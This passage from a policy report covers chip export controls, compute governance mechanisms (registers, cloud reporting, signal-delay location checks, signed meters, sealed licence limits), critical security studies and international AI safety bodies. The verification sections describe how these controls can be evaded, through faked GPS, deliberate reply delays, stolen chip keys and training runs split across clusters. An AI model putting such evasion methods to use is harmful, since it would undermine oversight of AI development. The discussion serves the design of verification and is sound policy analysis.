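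Singapore had started its own investigation before the rule. Chakraborty reports in *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair* that Singapore's police and customs service have been investigating since February 2025 whether several companies, including Megaspeed, made false declarations when buying servers. The investigation rests on Singapore's own law, so it does not depend on whether BIS can regulate cloud services.

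Foreign governments and companies can also send BIS comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, though the rule is already in force. US law exempts BIS from the usual duty to invite comments, and it invited none on the H200 rule in January. It did invite comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, but they were due on the same day as the main deadline for compliance.

A comment is most likely to influence points that BIS has not yet settled. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what it will consider when it reviews data-centre applications, or what will happen to an operator that applies within the 90 days but gets no licence. A&O Shearman adds that BIS has not defined the "significant volume" of computing that brings existing operators under the rule. Because the review factors are still open, a government could propose that BIS favour operators whose large customers test their models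 and report serious incidents. BIS would have to accept a purpose that none of its three rules has had so far, but it would not have to lower any security standard.

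## Using chips to check safety commitments

A government that supplies chips on condition that the buyer tests its models needs a way to check whether the buyer did. Compute governance means using chips and data centres to observe or influence how people develop and use AI. Its tools include ordinary records of sales and customers, as well as hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or around a chip that report or limit its use.

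### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning a seller can withhold it. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their work. A few firms control the supply. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of these claims better than others.

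The largest sites are still easy to detect, but about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025, so a site's size alone does not show whether it is being used for training. Smaller sites also matter more as training becomes more efficient. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 H800 chips in under two months. Those chips and their servers would draw roughly 3 megawatts, compared with 946 megawatts at Colossus 2. In a satellite image, a site housing them would look like an ordinary data centre.

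Sellers have only partly managed to withhold chips, since some buyers smuggle them or rent them offshore. Huawei also allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Withholding still limits how many chips a buyer can get.

Training operations are as easy to count as they were in 2024, but the count is now a worse guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI researchers estimated that year that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, so an agreement that limits training compute would have to keep lowering the limit. Developers also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training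 total. In reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards the good attempts, much of the work is inference, which a meter could easily count as ordinary use.

The concentration of supply has held up best. TSMC's share of foundry revenue has grown since 2024, and Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of AI compute. One company could therefore put a mechanism into most new AI chips, but not into Huawei's, which any agreement with China would have to cover.

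Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting compute governance to industrial-scale computing, which would leave out small specialised models.

### Registers and reports from cloud companies

The simplest tool is a chip register. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number, the seller records who bought it and where it will go, and the owner reports any later move or sale. Mobile phone networks already do something similar. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, describes how each phone sends its identification number when it tries to join a network, and the network rejects it if it has been reported stolen.

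A chip register shows who last reported having each chip. Unlike a phone, a chip works without joining anyone else's network, so an owner who lies in the register faces no consequences until an inspector visits. At Megaspeed's Malaysian site, the inspector could have checked the serial numbers of the unopened equipment against a register.

Cloud companies can report how customers use chips after installation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares their possible role to that of banks, which must identify customers and keep records to prevent money laundering. A cloud company would confirm a customer's identity, then use its billing and hardware data to work out how many chips the customer used and for how long. It would also use software to look for signs of training, such as thousands of chips running at a steady high rate and exchanging data in regular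 patterns. If the customer's total computing use passed a threshold, the company would tell the government.

These reports can show roughly what kind of work a customer did and how much compute it took. Heim and colleagues find that, without access to the customer's code and data, the cloud company cannot tell what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. A customer can also split a run between several cloud companies, or add pointless calculations to disguise it. A developer with its own data centre would be reporting on itself. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set out to require such reports on foreign customers' large training runs.

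### Finding a chip by signal delay

A location check tests whether a chip is where the register puts it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If the nearest trusted server, called a landmark, is in Singapore, the check goes as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a message that it could not have predicted.
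2. The chip signs the message with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and sends it back.
3. The landmark uses the matching public key to confirm which chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction:

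300 km per millisecond × 5 milliseconds = 1,500 km

Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a signal from Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. That rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A reply after 14 milliseconds would not rule out Hainan, because the chip could be up to 2,100 kilometres away. Light travels through optical fibre at only two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce the 1,500-kilometre limit to 1,000 kilometres. However, someone cheating could beat that lower limit with a radio or satellite link.

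Honest owners may have trouble passing a location check because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are 7,500 kilometres apart. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS judged that the strict speed-of-light test might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. More landmarks would help, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles (100 kilometres), while IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method. Either is usually enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

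Satellite positioning is far more precise than signal delay, but IAPS notes that researchers have faked a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment. Signal delay is harder to fake, but an owner can still slow a chip's replies. This widens the area where the chip might be, so a regulator would have to treat slow chips as suspect. In one experiment cited by IAPS, deliberate delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 per cent chance of escaping notice.

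A more serious attack is to steal the chip's private key. The owner could then load the key onto another machine in Malaysia, which would respond to the landmark while the real chip ran in China. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their prototype was up to 100 per cent accurate, but only in small-scale tests. Even a perfect location check would not catch a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia.

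### Signed records and sealed limits

Chips could also record how much work they do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter inside the chip that counts its clock cycles, the ticks that pace its calculations. A protected part of the chip signs the count with the private key, and an outside verifier checks the signature and adds up the counts from all the chips. This proves that certain chips did a certain amount of work. The method fails if the owner tampers with the meter or leaves some chips out of the total. Under a related proposal, developers would save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training so that a verifier could compare them with the reported work.

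A chip could enforce a limit as well as report its work. One design caps how many other chips each chip can exchange data with at high speed, since frontier training needs many chips in constant contact. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could get around the cap by splitting a training run between clusters that look separate and using a few altered chips to carry combined updates between them. The cap will also become less effective as developers get better at training across distant sites, which they want to do anyway.

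Another design makes the chip depend on a digital licence, which is separate from an export licence. The licence allows a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops until it receives another. Each licence is issued for one chip and has a higher number than the last, so the owner cannot use it on another chip or use it twice. Intel already sells a version of this, in which customers pay to unlock functions of a processor they own.

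Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would make such limits programmable. Each accelerator would sit in a sealed module with a separate security processor, which would check the data and instructions going in and out. The processor would apply rules that authorised parties could update, and an attempt to open the module would erase its keys. The rules might allow any training run up to a certain size, then require signed approval to continue. In principle, they could also require proof that the developer had run a safety test. But one overlooked flaw in the code or the seal could defeat the system. A tamper-proof enclosure also makes it harder to cool the accelerators, which give off a lot of heat.

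How secure these mechanisms need to be depends on who might attack them. A modest risk of discovery may deter a cloud company that fears losing its supplier. A government that wants a military advantage could spend heavily on breaking the chips and might not care who found out. O'Gara and colleagues call for much more research on tamper resistance before anyone relies on the mechanisms against such an opponent, so the evidence for using them between rival states is still weak.

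### What Nvidia sells and what Congress may require

Nvidia already offers part of this in a free service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, a program on each server collects data about the chips' health and settings. The chips sign evidence of their identity and configuration, and another Nvidia service checks it daily. The signed checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so they don't cover the H100. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and signal delay to assess location.

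Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was optional at first, and Wccftech reported that it showed the country in which a chip was operating. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date or list of chip models. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites but has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips, while the Colossus 2 site alone has at least four times as many.

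| Mechanism | In use by December 2026 | Prototype or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sellers' own records; shipment reports under US rules | International register (proposal) |
| Cloud reporting | Customer checks under US export rules | Reports on large training runs (proposal) |
| Location check | Nvidia's service, for some customers | Physical fingerprints instead of keys (prototype) |
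| Signed records | Proof of a chip's identity and settings | Proof of how much computing it did (proposal) |
| Limits in hardware | Paid unlocking of some Intel functions | Sealed programmable module (early designs) |

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

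The Chip Security Act requires less than some of its supporters suggest. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department could choose inspections or statements by companies instead of location verification, which a congressional press release, reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, presents as a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move the chips first. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require a "kill switch", a means of disabling chips remotely.

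The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but its announcement two weeks later makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. The Act deals only with chips that end up in the wrong country, not with measuring training runs or checking safety tests, though a safety agreement could use the same chip identities and landmarks.

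### A limit on training runs, from declaration to inspection

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for tools that could check commitments about AI development. If the United States, China and several other countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, for example, such tools would have to check whether anyone had exceeded that limit.

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak would need about 29 million days to do that much work. A group of 290,000 could finish in 100 days, and Huawei's Horinger site would need about a year. A state that hid 29,000 H100s from inspectors would need almost three years. The agreement could therefore tolerate small gaps in its records, but not one as large as the stock of smuggled chips in China, which Epoch AI puts at 660,000 H100 equivalents. Used together, those chips could break the limit in about six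 weeks.

Each government would first declare its large data centres and enter their chips in a shared register. Manufacturers would supply the keys that identify the chips, so Nvidia would vouch for most American chips and Huawei for its own, which would reassure neither the American nor the Chinese government. An international office could hold the register, but its staff would then have a list of every major site, including any used for military work. Governments might agree to reveal only totals at first, and open individual entries when an inspector asked for them.

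Landmarks would then check the declared locations. If China ran all the landmarks near Chinese sites, it could report false times, and the United States could do the same at home. Each side would want its own landmarks on the other's territory, along with a method that still works if a share of the landmark servers are compromised, such as the one O'Gara and colleagues describe. The location data need not reveal anything about a developer's code, but it would show when a company opened a site or moved its chips.

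Next, the chips would report how much computing they had done. Chips already in data centres may lack a suitable meter, and changes to chip designs can take years to reach production. Even if every new chip had a meter, there would still be enough older chips to exceed a fixed limit on computing, so inspectors would need another way to monitor the sites that use them.

The international office would also need to decide which work counted as training. A cloud company or the developer could supply the evidence, and both would want to protect commercial secrets. Signed totals would reveal fairly little, but more detailed records could show rivals how a developer trains its models. The parties would probably argue most over this classification, because the limit depends on separating training from inference, and reinforcement learning mixes the two.

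Finally, inspectors would visit sites at short notice. They would match serial numbers to the register, look for broken seals and for cables to undeclared machines, and take a few chips away for examination. They would not need a copy of the model's weights. If the totals did not add up, they could ask the developer to account for the missing work, and report a refusal to the other governments. A successful inspection would show that nobody had exceeded the limit with the declared chips. Governments would have to use satellites, power records and intelligence agencies to look for undeclared ones.

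### Who would control the controls

The United States could use features like these to impose its own rules on everyone who buys American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways to control a device or extract information from it. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features but presented no technical proof at the time, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The concern about American control would remain even if the H20 had none. O'Gara and colleagues themselves write of rules "agreed by democratic nations", a group that excludes China and many other buyers.

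Buyers have less reason to object to location checks than to sealed limits. A chip that only responds to a landmark server, a computer at a known location, reveals its approximate position but keeps working. A chip that needs its licence renewed stops working if the issuer refuses, and buyers in Brazil or Indonesia would have as much reason to worry about that as buyers in China. However, the company that signs a chip's software updates could later add a restriction to a chip that now only reports its location. Buyers would therefore have more reason to trust a promise not to include a kill switch if someone outside the company could verify it.

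Publishing a design can reduce how much customers have to take on trust. Nvidia releases the source code of its Fleet Intelligence program, so customers can see what data leaves their servers. They still have to trust Nvidia's service to judge the signed evidence, and they cannot tell from the code whether the chip contains anything else. Independent laboratories could compare randomly chosen chips with a published design, but the work is slow and destroys the chips. Nvidia would also have to reveal much more than it does now.

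Governments could also share the keys. A chip might accept a new limit only if three of five governments had signed it. If all five had to sign, any one of them could block a change, including one that fixed a dangerous flaw. Either arrangement would be worthless if the manufacturer kept a master key or could replace the chip's software without the governments' approval, so software updates would need shared signatures too. No AI chip on sale works this way. O'Gara and colleagues list licences issued by several parties as a subject for research.

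Joint inspection needs less new technology. Chinese and American engineers could try together to break a proposed chip module before either government relied on it, following the Cold War example of joint work on nuclear verification. Each side would learn something about the other's methods of attack, so they might want to start with older chips or specially built test modules.

Nvidia's new requirement has none of these protections. The location data goes to the company renting out the chips and, through audits, to BIS. Nvidia has not announced any role for the government of the country where the chips are. But customers can download their Fleet Intelligence reports, so Malaysia could approve a data centre only if the operator agrees to send the same reports to a Malaysian regulator. Malaysia could then check American claims about chips on its territory without making chips or persuading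 Nvidia to change them.

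## Asking whose security a chip policy serves

The US and Chinese governments both cite national security when they restrict trade in chips or minerals. Their decisions also affect people who have no vote in either country, such as data-centre workers in Malaysia. Scholars in critical security studies ask who defines security, for whom, and at whose cost. European scholars developed several of the field's approaches as alternatives to the theories that dominate in the United States, as Croft explains.

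### Four approaches

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how an ordinary political issue becomes a security issue, a process it calls securitization. Someone with authority presents the issue as a threat to the survival of a "referent object", meaning something valued, such as a state. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can break rules that would normally bind them. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, an academic website, the book compares securitization to making a bet or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. Buzan and Wæver gave a looser definition in 2003, quoted in Stritzel (2007), under which the audience must accept a call for exceptional measures but the measures need not follow. Neither definition depends on whether the threat is real.

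Ken Booth's *Security and emancipation* (1991) defines emancipation as freeing people from constraints that stop them doing what they would choose, including war, poverty, poor education and political oppression. "Emancipation, not power or order, produces true security," Booth writes (quoted in E-International Relations' *World Security in the 21st Century*). Someone who agreed with Booth would ask whether an export control leaves people freer, including people in the country it targets.

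The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994* also put people first when it introduced the idea of human security, meaning the security of people rather than territories. *Human Development and Human Security* (2021) lists its seven parts as economic, food, health, environmental, personal, communal and political security. An analyst using this approach looks for changes in people's income, health or physical safety, some of which are measurable.

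Postcolonial scholars study how colonial rule still shapes politics and ideas. In *The postcolonial moment in security studies*, Barkawi and Laffey (2006) object that security scholars write history around the great powers. Many American policymakers, for example, treated wars of independence as episodes in the Cold War. Barkawi and Laffey want scholars to study strong and weak countries together, because both shape events. They also criticise approaches like Booth's for taking their idea of emancipation from European thought and seeing the weak mainly as people to rescue.

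An early dispute over computer exports illustrates their point. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* describes how India tried to buy a US supercomputer in the 1980s to forecast the monsoon. The Pentagon opposed the sale because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, but the US Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray machine. In 1988 India set up its own supercomputing centre, which had a machine running by 1991. A history that covered only Washington and Moscow would leave out India's reason for wanting the computer and its decision to build its own.

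### Six questions for a chip policy

An analyst can turn these approaches into six questions about any control on chips or minerals:

1. What does the government say it is protecting?
2. Who declared the threat?
3. Which audience accepted the claim?
4. What exceptional measure followed?
5. Who became less secure?
6. Whom did the government not ask?

BIS gave military reasons for the US chip controls of October 2022, but it also cited surveillance that violates human rights. It therefore claimed to be protecting people in China as well as in the United States. Three weeks before the rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. That aim is broader than keeping chips out of weapons, and it could justify restrictions on almost any Chinese buyer.

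Both parties in Congress largely accepted the claim. The Dutch and Japanese governments went along with much of it after months of negotiation. BIS invited public comments only when it issued the rule. The exceptional measure was applying US law to chips made in Taiwan, though the earlier rule against Huawei had set a precedent.

Chinese developers lost access to the best chips, as BIS intended. The rule also barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and some engineers had to leave their jobs. There is much less reason to think the rule made anyone in China safer from surveillance, because facial recognition can run on chips far weaker than those BIS restricted, and Chinese police already had camera networks that used it. BIS did not ask the people under surveillance what would help them, and doing so would have been difficult.

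China's licence requirement for seven rare earths, introduced in April 2025, has a similar official justification. The Commerce Ministry said it was safeguarding national security and meeting non-proliferation obligations. But it announced the control two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which suggests that retaliation was at least part of the motive. The audience is harder to identify, and the idea of an audience works better for democracies. China has no independent parliament or press that could reject the ministry's claim, so an analyst would have to look for acceptance among officials and companies.

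Carmakers in several countries stopped some production lines within about two months of China's export control because they could not get magnets, so the control affected workers with no connection to weapons. Much of the heavy rare-earth ore that China refines comes from mines in Kachin State in northern Myanmar. People there had no part in the dispute, and they live with polluted streams whether or not Beijing grants export licences.

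Both governments later treated such threats as negotiable, when Trump allowed H200 sales to China and when the two sides agreed to the Busan truce. Officials may have believed in the threats and decided that retaliation was a greater danger. But these reversals are a good reason to ask for evidence the next time either government cites such a threat.

### National security, human security and AI safety

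National security is about the survival and power of a state, human security is about people's lives, and AI safety is about preventing serious harm from AI systems. A policy can help with one and do little for the others. TSMC's new factories in Arizona, which the US government subsidised, make the United States less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan. They bring jobs to people in Phoenix, but also more demand for water in a desert and more work with hazardous chemicals. They don't directly improve AI safety, because TSMC makes the same chips however careful the developer is.

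Some writers on national security do consider all three. In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) compare the importance of chips to the United States with that of oil. They also recommend ethical norms for AI, environmental policies for chipmaking and international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials.

Pursuing national security can also make AI less safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China is pushing the US military to adopt AI before anyone has shown that it is safe enough. They add that unreliable systems could cause military mistakes and weaken the country. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people. Starr thought experts should measure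 risks and democratic institutions should decide how much to accept. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI, so developers are largely setting their own. Khlaaf and Myers West argue from history and engineering practice, and do not measure how often arms-race pressure has led to unsafe use.

Research on AI safety may also neglect the people AI harms now. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities.

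The study's definitions explain part of this gap. They class most work on social bias as ethics, and a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as a mention of harm to people. A paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore count as not mentioning harm to people. But catastrophes did not get much attention either. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about dangerous capabilities, biological risk, deceptive models or keeping AI under control. Companies and institutes publish much of that work outside conferences, so the count understates it.

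### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British government was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is strong evidence of a shift in emphasis, because the government named subjects it was setting aside.

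The renaming is weaker evidence of a change in the institute's daily work. Kyle said the work would not change, and much of the institute's testing had focused on weapons and cyberattacks from the start. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund for research on making advanced AI behave as its developers intend, which is a traditional safety topic. Fraud and child abuse harm individuals more than the state, so the new name also covers some human security.

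The change is most likely to hurt people whom AI treats unfairly, for example when they apply for a job. Other British regulators deal with discrimination, but they do not have the institute's access to unreleased models. Four months later, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Human costs along the supply chain

Testing AI models would do nothing for the people who make the chips or live near the mines and factories. Chemicals are one of the main dangers in the factories. In the 2020 workplace study that Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite, only 29 per cent of the chemical ingredients had occupational exposure limits. Without a limit, inspectors have no agreed level to enforce, though the lack of one does not prove that workers are being harmed. The toxic substances factories used most often in the study were carcinogens, followed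 by substances that harm reproduction. Other research that Arnez-Jordan and colleagues review links the work to leukaemia, several other cancers and miscarriages.

Workers have won some recognition of these risks. In 2018, after families had campaigned for more than a decade, Samsung apologised to factory workers who had fallen ill and agreed to compensate them.

Water use is easy to exaggerate. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite research that puts it at thousands of tonnes of very pure water per square metre of wafer. Even 1,000 tonnes per square metre would mean about 70 tonnes for a 300-millimetre wafer, which looks too high. TSMC used roughly 100 million tonnes of water in 2023 and shipped about 12 million wafers of that size, which works out to about 8 tonnes per wafer. A wafer holds about sixty H100 processors, so each processor takes around 130 litres.

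Where and when chip factories use water matters more than how much they use in total. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government stopped irrigating tens of thousands of hectares of farmland and compensated the farmers, while chip factories kept running.

Mining conditions are harder to document. *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) summarises a discussion among researchers, including specialists on the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), Argentina and Chile. Participants thought there were plenty of rules against abuses but little enforcement. To keep their access to minerals, companies in the DRC had often disregarded violations of people's rights. In Argentina, growing Chinese investment in lithium had bypassed important steps in environmental licensing and consultation. Participants thought financial pressure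 had more influence, for example when the International Monetary Fund threatened to suspend a $300 million loan to the DRC over an undisclosed contract.

The summary does not identify the speakers or claim that they agreed, so it is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for proving any single abuse. AI chips also account for little of this mining. Most lithium and cobalt goes into batteries, so chipmakers could stop buying both without much effect on the mines. Electronics companies have more influence over tantalum because they buy a large share of it.

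Arnez-Jordan and colleagues also held a workshop in early 2025 to find out how experts think these problems are connected, and reported the results in 2026. Two chipmakers, Infineon and Sony, helped organise it. Of the 18 participants, nine came from industry, five from universities and four from policy organisations. On the first day, small groups mapped problems along the supply chain, ranked them by likelihood and severity, and suggested remedies. On the second, they imagined an ideal industry in 2030 or later and listed what governments, companies and others would have to do to get there. Four researchers then sorted the worksheets and notes into nine kinds of problem and eleven kinds of recommendation.

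The researchers identified three tensions in the results. Countries that duplicate factories for national security increase the use of water, energy and long-lasting chemicals. Secrecy about suppliers hides harm to workers and the environment. High costs and export controls keep smaller countries from learning how to make chips. Participants proposed a traffic-light label for the emissions from making a device, cooperation agreements between chipmaking regions, and funding to share expertise.

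Nobody at the workshop measured these effects. Two small factories may be less efficient than one large one, for example, but they would not necessarily use much more water. Most participants were based in Germany or elsewhere in Europe, and few were women. The workshop is therefore better evidence of what European specialists worry about than of what workers or mining communities would choose. The researchers recommend repeating it with workers further up the supply chain and people who live near mines and factories.

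### Objections and replies

Officials can object that the threats they face are real. India had a nuclear weapons programme when the Pentagon opposed the supercomputer sale, and it tested weapons in 1998. The Cairo Review also acknowledges that AI has uses in intelligence, logistics and cyberwarfare. An analyst who studied only how leaders talk about threats could give little help to an official deciding whether to sell chips to a missile laboratory. The objection is weaker against Booth's approach, which allows for objective threats, as E-International Relations points out.

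But even when a threat is real, a particular control may not reduce it. The Cairo Review recommends checking whether chip controls achieve their goals, and whether they are meant to protect security or domestic industry. Critics of security policy should apply the same standard to their own claims. Khlaaf and Myers West describe existential risks from AI as speculative. That may be fair for some of these risks, but developers took the risk of biological weapons seriously enough to add safeguards in 2025.

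Another objection is that human security covers too much. If low wages, floods and invasions all count as insecurity, the concept cannot help an official decide which to deal with first. The political scientist Roland Paris made this case in 2001, and Wæver had already warned that security could expand to include all of politics.

Supporters can reply by narrowing the concept. *AI For Human Security* (Corrigan, 2024) considers "freedom from fear", meaning protection from violence and abuses of basic rights, but not "freedom from want". An analyst of chip policy could count only death, serious illness or injury, forced labour and loss of livelihood to which the policy plausibly contributes. Leukaemia among factory workers would then count against a plan to subsidise a new factory, but probably not against an export control.

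Critical security studies also provides no rule for deciding what to do. Suppose BIS receives a licence application for a Malaysian data centre whose customers include a hospital group and a Chinese military contractor. The six questions help identify who would gain and lose, but they don't determine whether BIS should grant the licence.

The Cairo Review has the same problem. It argues that restricting AI infrastructure may be unjust because it puts some trading partners at an unfair disadvantage, coerces people, and withholds a resource that an interdependent economy needs. It also objects to weighing claims of justice against national security, because some of them may be too strict to trade off. But it does not support unrestricted access either. It recommends limiting controls to "truly strategic technologies" without specifying which those are.

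The six questions are sounder than the theories behind them. An analyst can ask whom a policy protects without accepting that only emancipation produces true security, and can record who loses without calling every loss a security threat. Securitization theory is still useful for explaining how a control won support, but not for judging whether the control was justified.

Governments could use the questions much as they use environmental impact assessments. Officials who have to publish an assessment before building a dam find it harder to ignore the people downstream, though they still decide whether to build it. Before restricting chips, a government could publish its evidence of the threat, let those likely to lose out respond, and set a date to check whether the control had worked. Under Starr's approach, experts would estimate the harms and democratic institutions would decide how much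 to accept. This works less well when the people harmed live in another country, because they cannot vote for the politicians who decide.

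## Counting who takes part in AI safety decisions

A government with no say over another country's chip policy may still have a seat on a body that deals with AI safety. The table lists the main bodies and rates them by the four degrees of participation: being informed, being consulted, having a vote and being able to block decisions.

| Body | Members | What it can decide | Degree of participation |
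|---|---|---|---|
| Summits, from Bletchley Park (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | 28 countries and the EU signed the first declaration; 91 countries and organisations back the latest | The wording of a voluntary declaration | Consulted |
| International network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Shared methods for testing models | Consulted |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Advisers from over 30 countries and organisations | Nothing, as the writers control the text | Consulted |
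| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Its own findings | A vote on who sits on it; informed of its findings |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Nothing binding | Consulted |
| US–China dialogue | United States and China | Whatever the two agree on | Able to block, for these two; others informed at most |
| White House accord | US government and six companies | The companies' own controls and audits | No role for other governments |

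None of these bodies gives a country a vote on whether a company may release a model.

### What the bodies do

The summits have grown but moved away from safety. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. Chesterman (2026) reports in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that many attendees compared the Paris summit to a trade show. A government can refuse to sign a summit declaration but cannot stop others from signing it. Dozens of governments signed the Paris statement even though the United States and Britain refused.

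*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later. Secure and trusted systems are one of the declaration's seven themes, which also include economic growth and access to AI resources. A revised draft published by the Council of the EU before the summit refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", which helps explain how the United States and China could both agree.

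The network of testing institutes is much smaller but does more practical work. The AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's member, lists the others as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. China, India and all of Latin America are outside the network. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government announced that the network would be renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Members compare ways of testing models, so a country that joins gains skills it would not get by signing a declaration. But the network cannot make a developer hand over a model or act on a test result.

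The UN's two bodies are open to far more countries. The General Assembly created them in August 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed the scientific panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against the appointments but had no veto. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the panel's preliminary report, which found that robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents were lacking and that AI governance was largely voluntary and concentrated in companies. Governments drew on the report at the UN's 2026 meeting in Geneva, but the Global Dialogue has no power to turn such findings into rules.

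The United States and China can decide more by themselves, at least in principle. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump had changed the US government's name for AI to "super intelligence" by executive order, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). Either government can block a decision by refusing to agree. A third country harmed by an American or Chinese model is not part of the dialogue.

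Four days after that announcement, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

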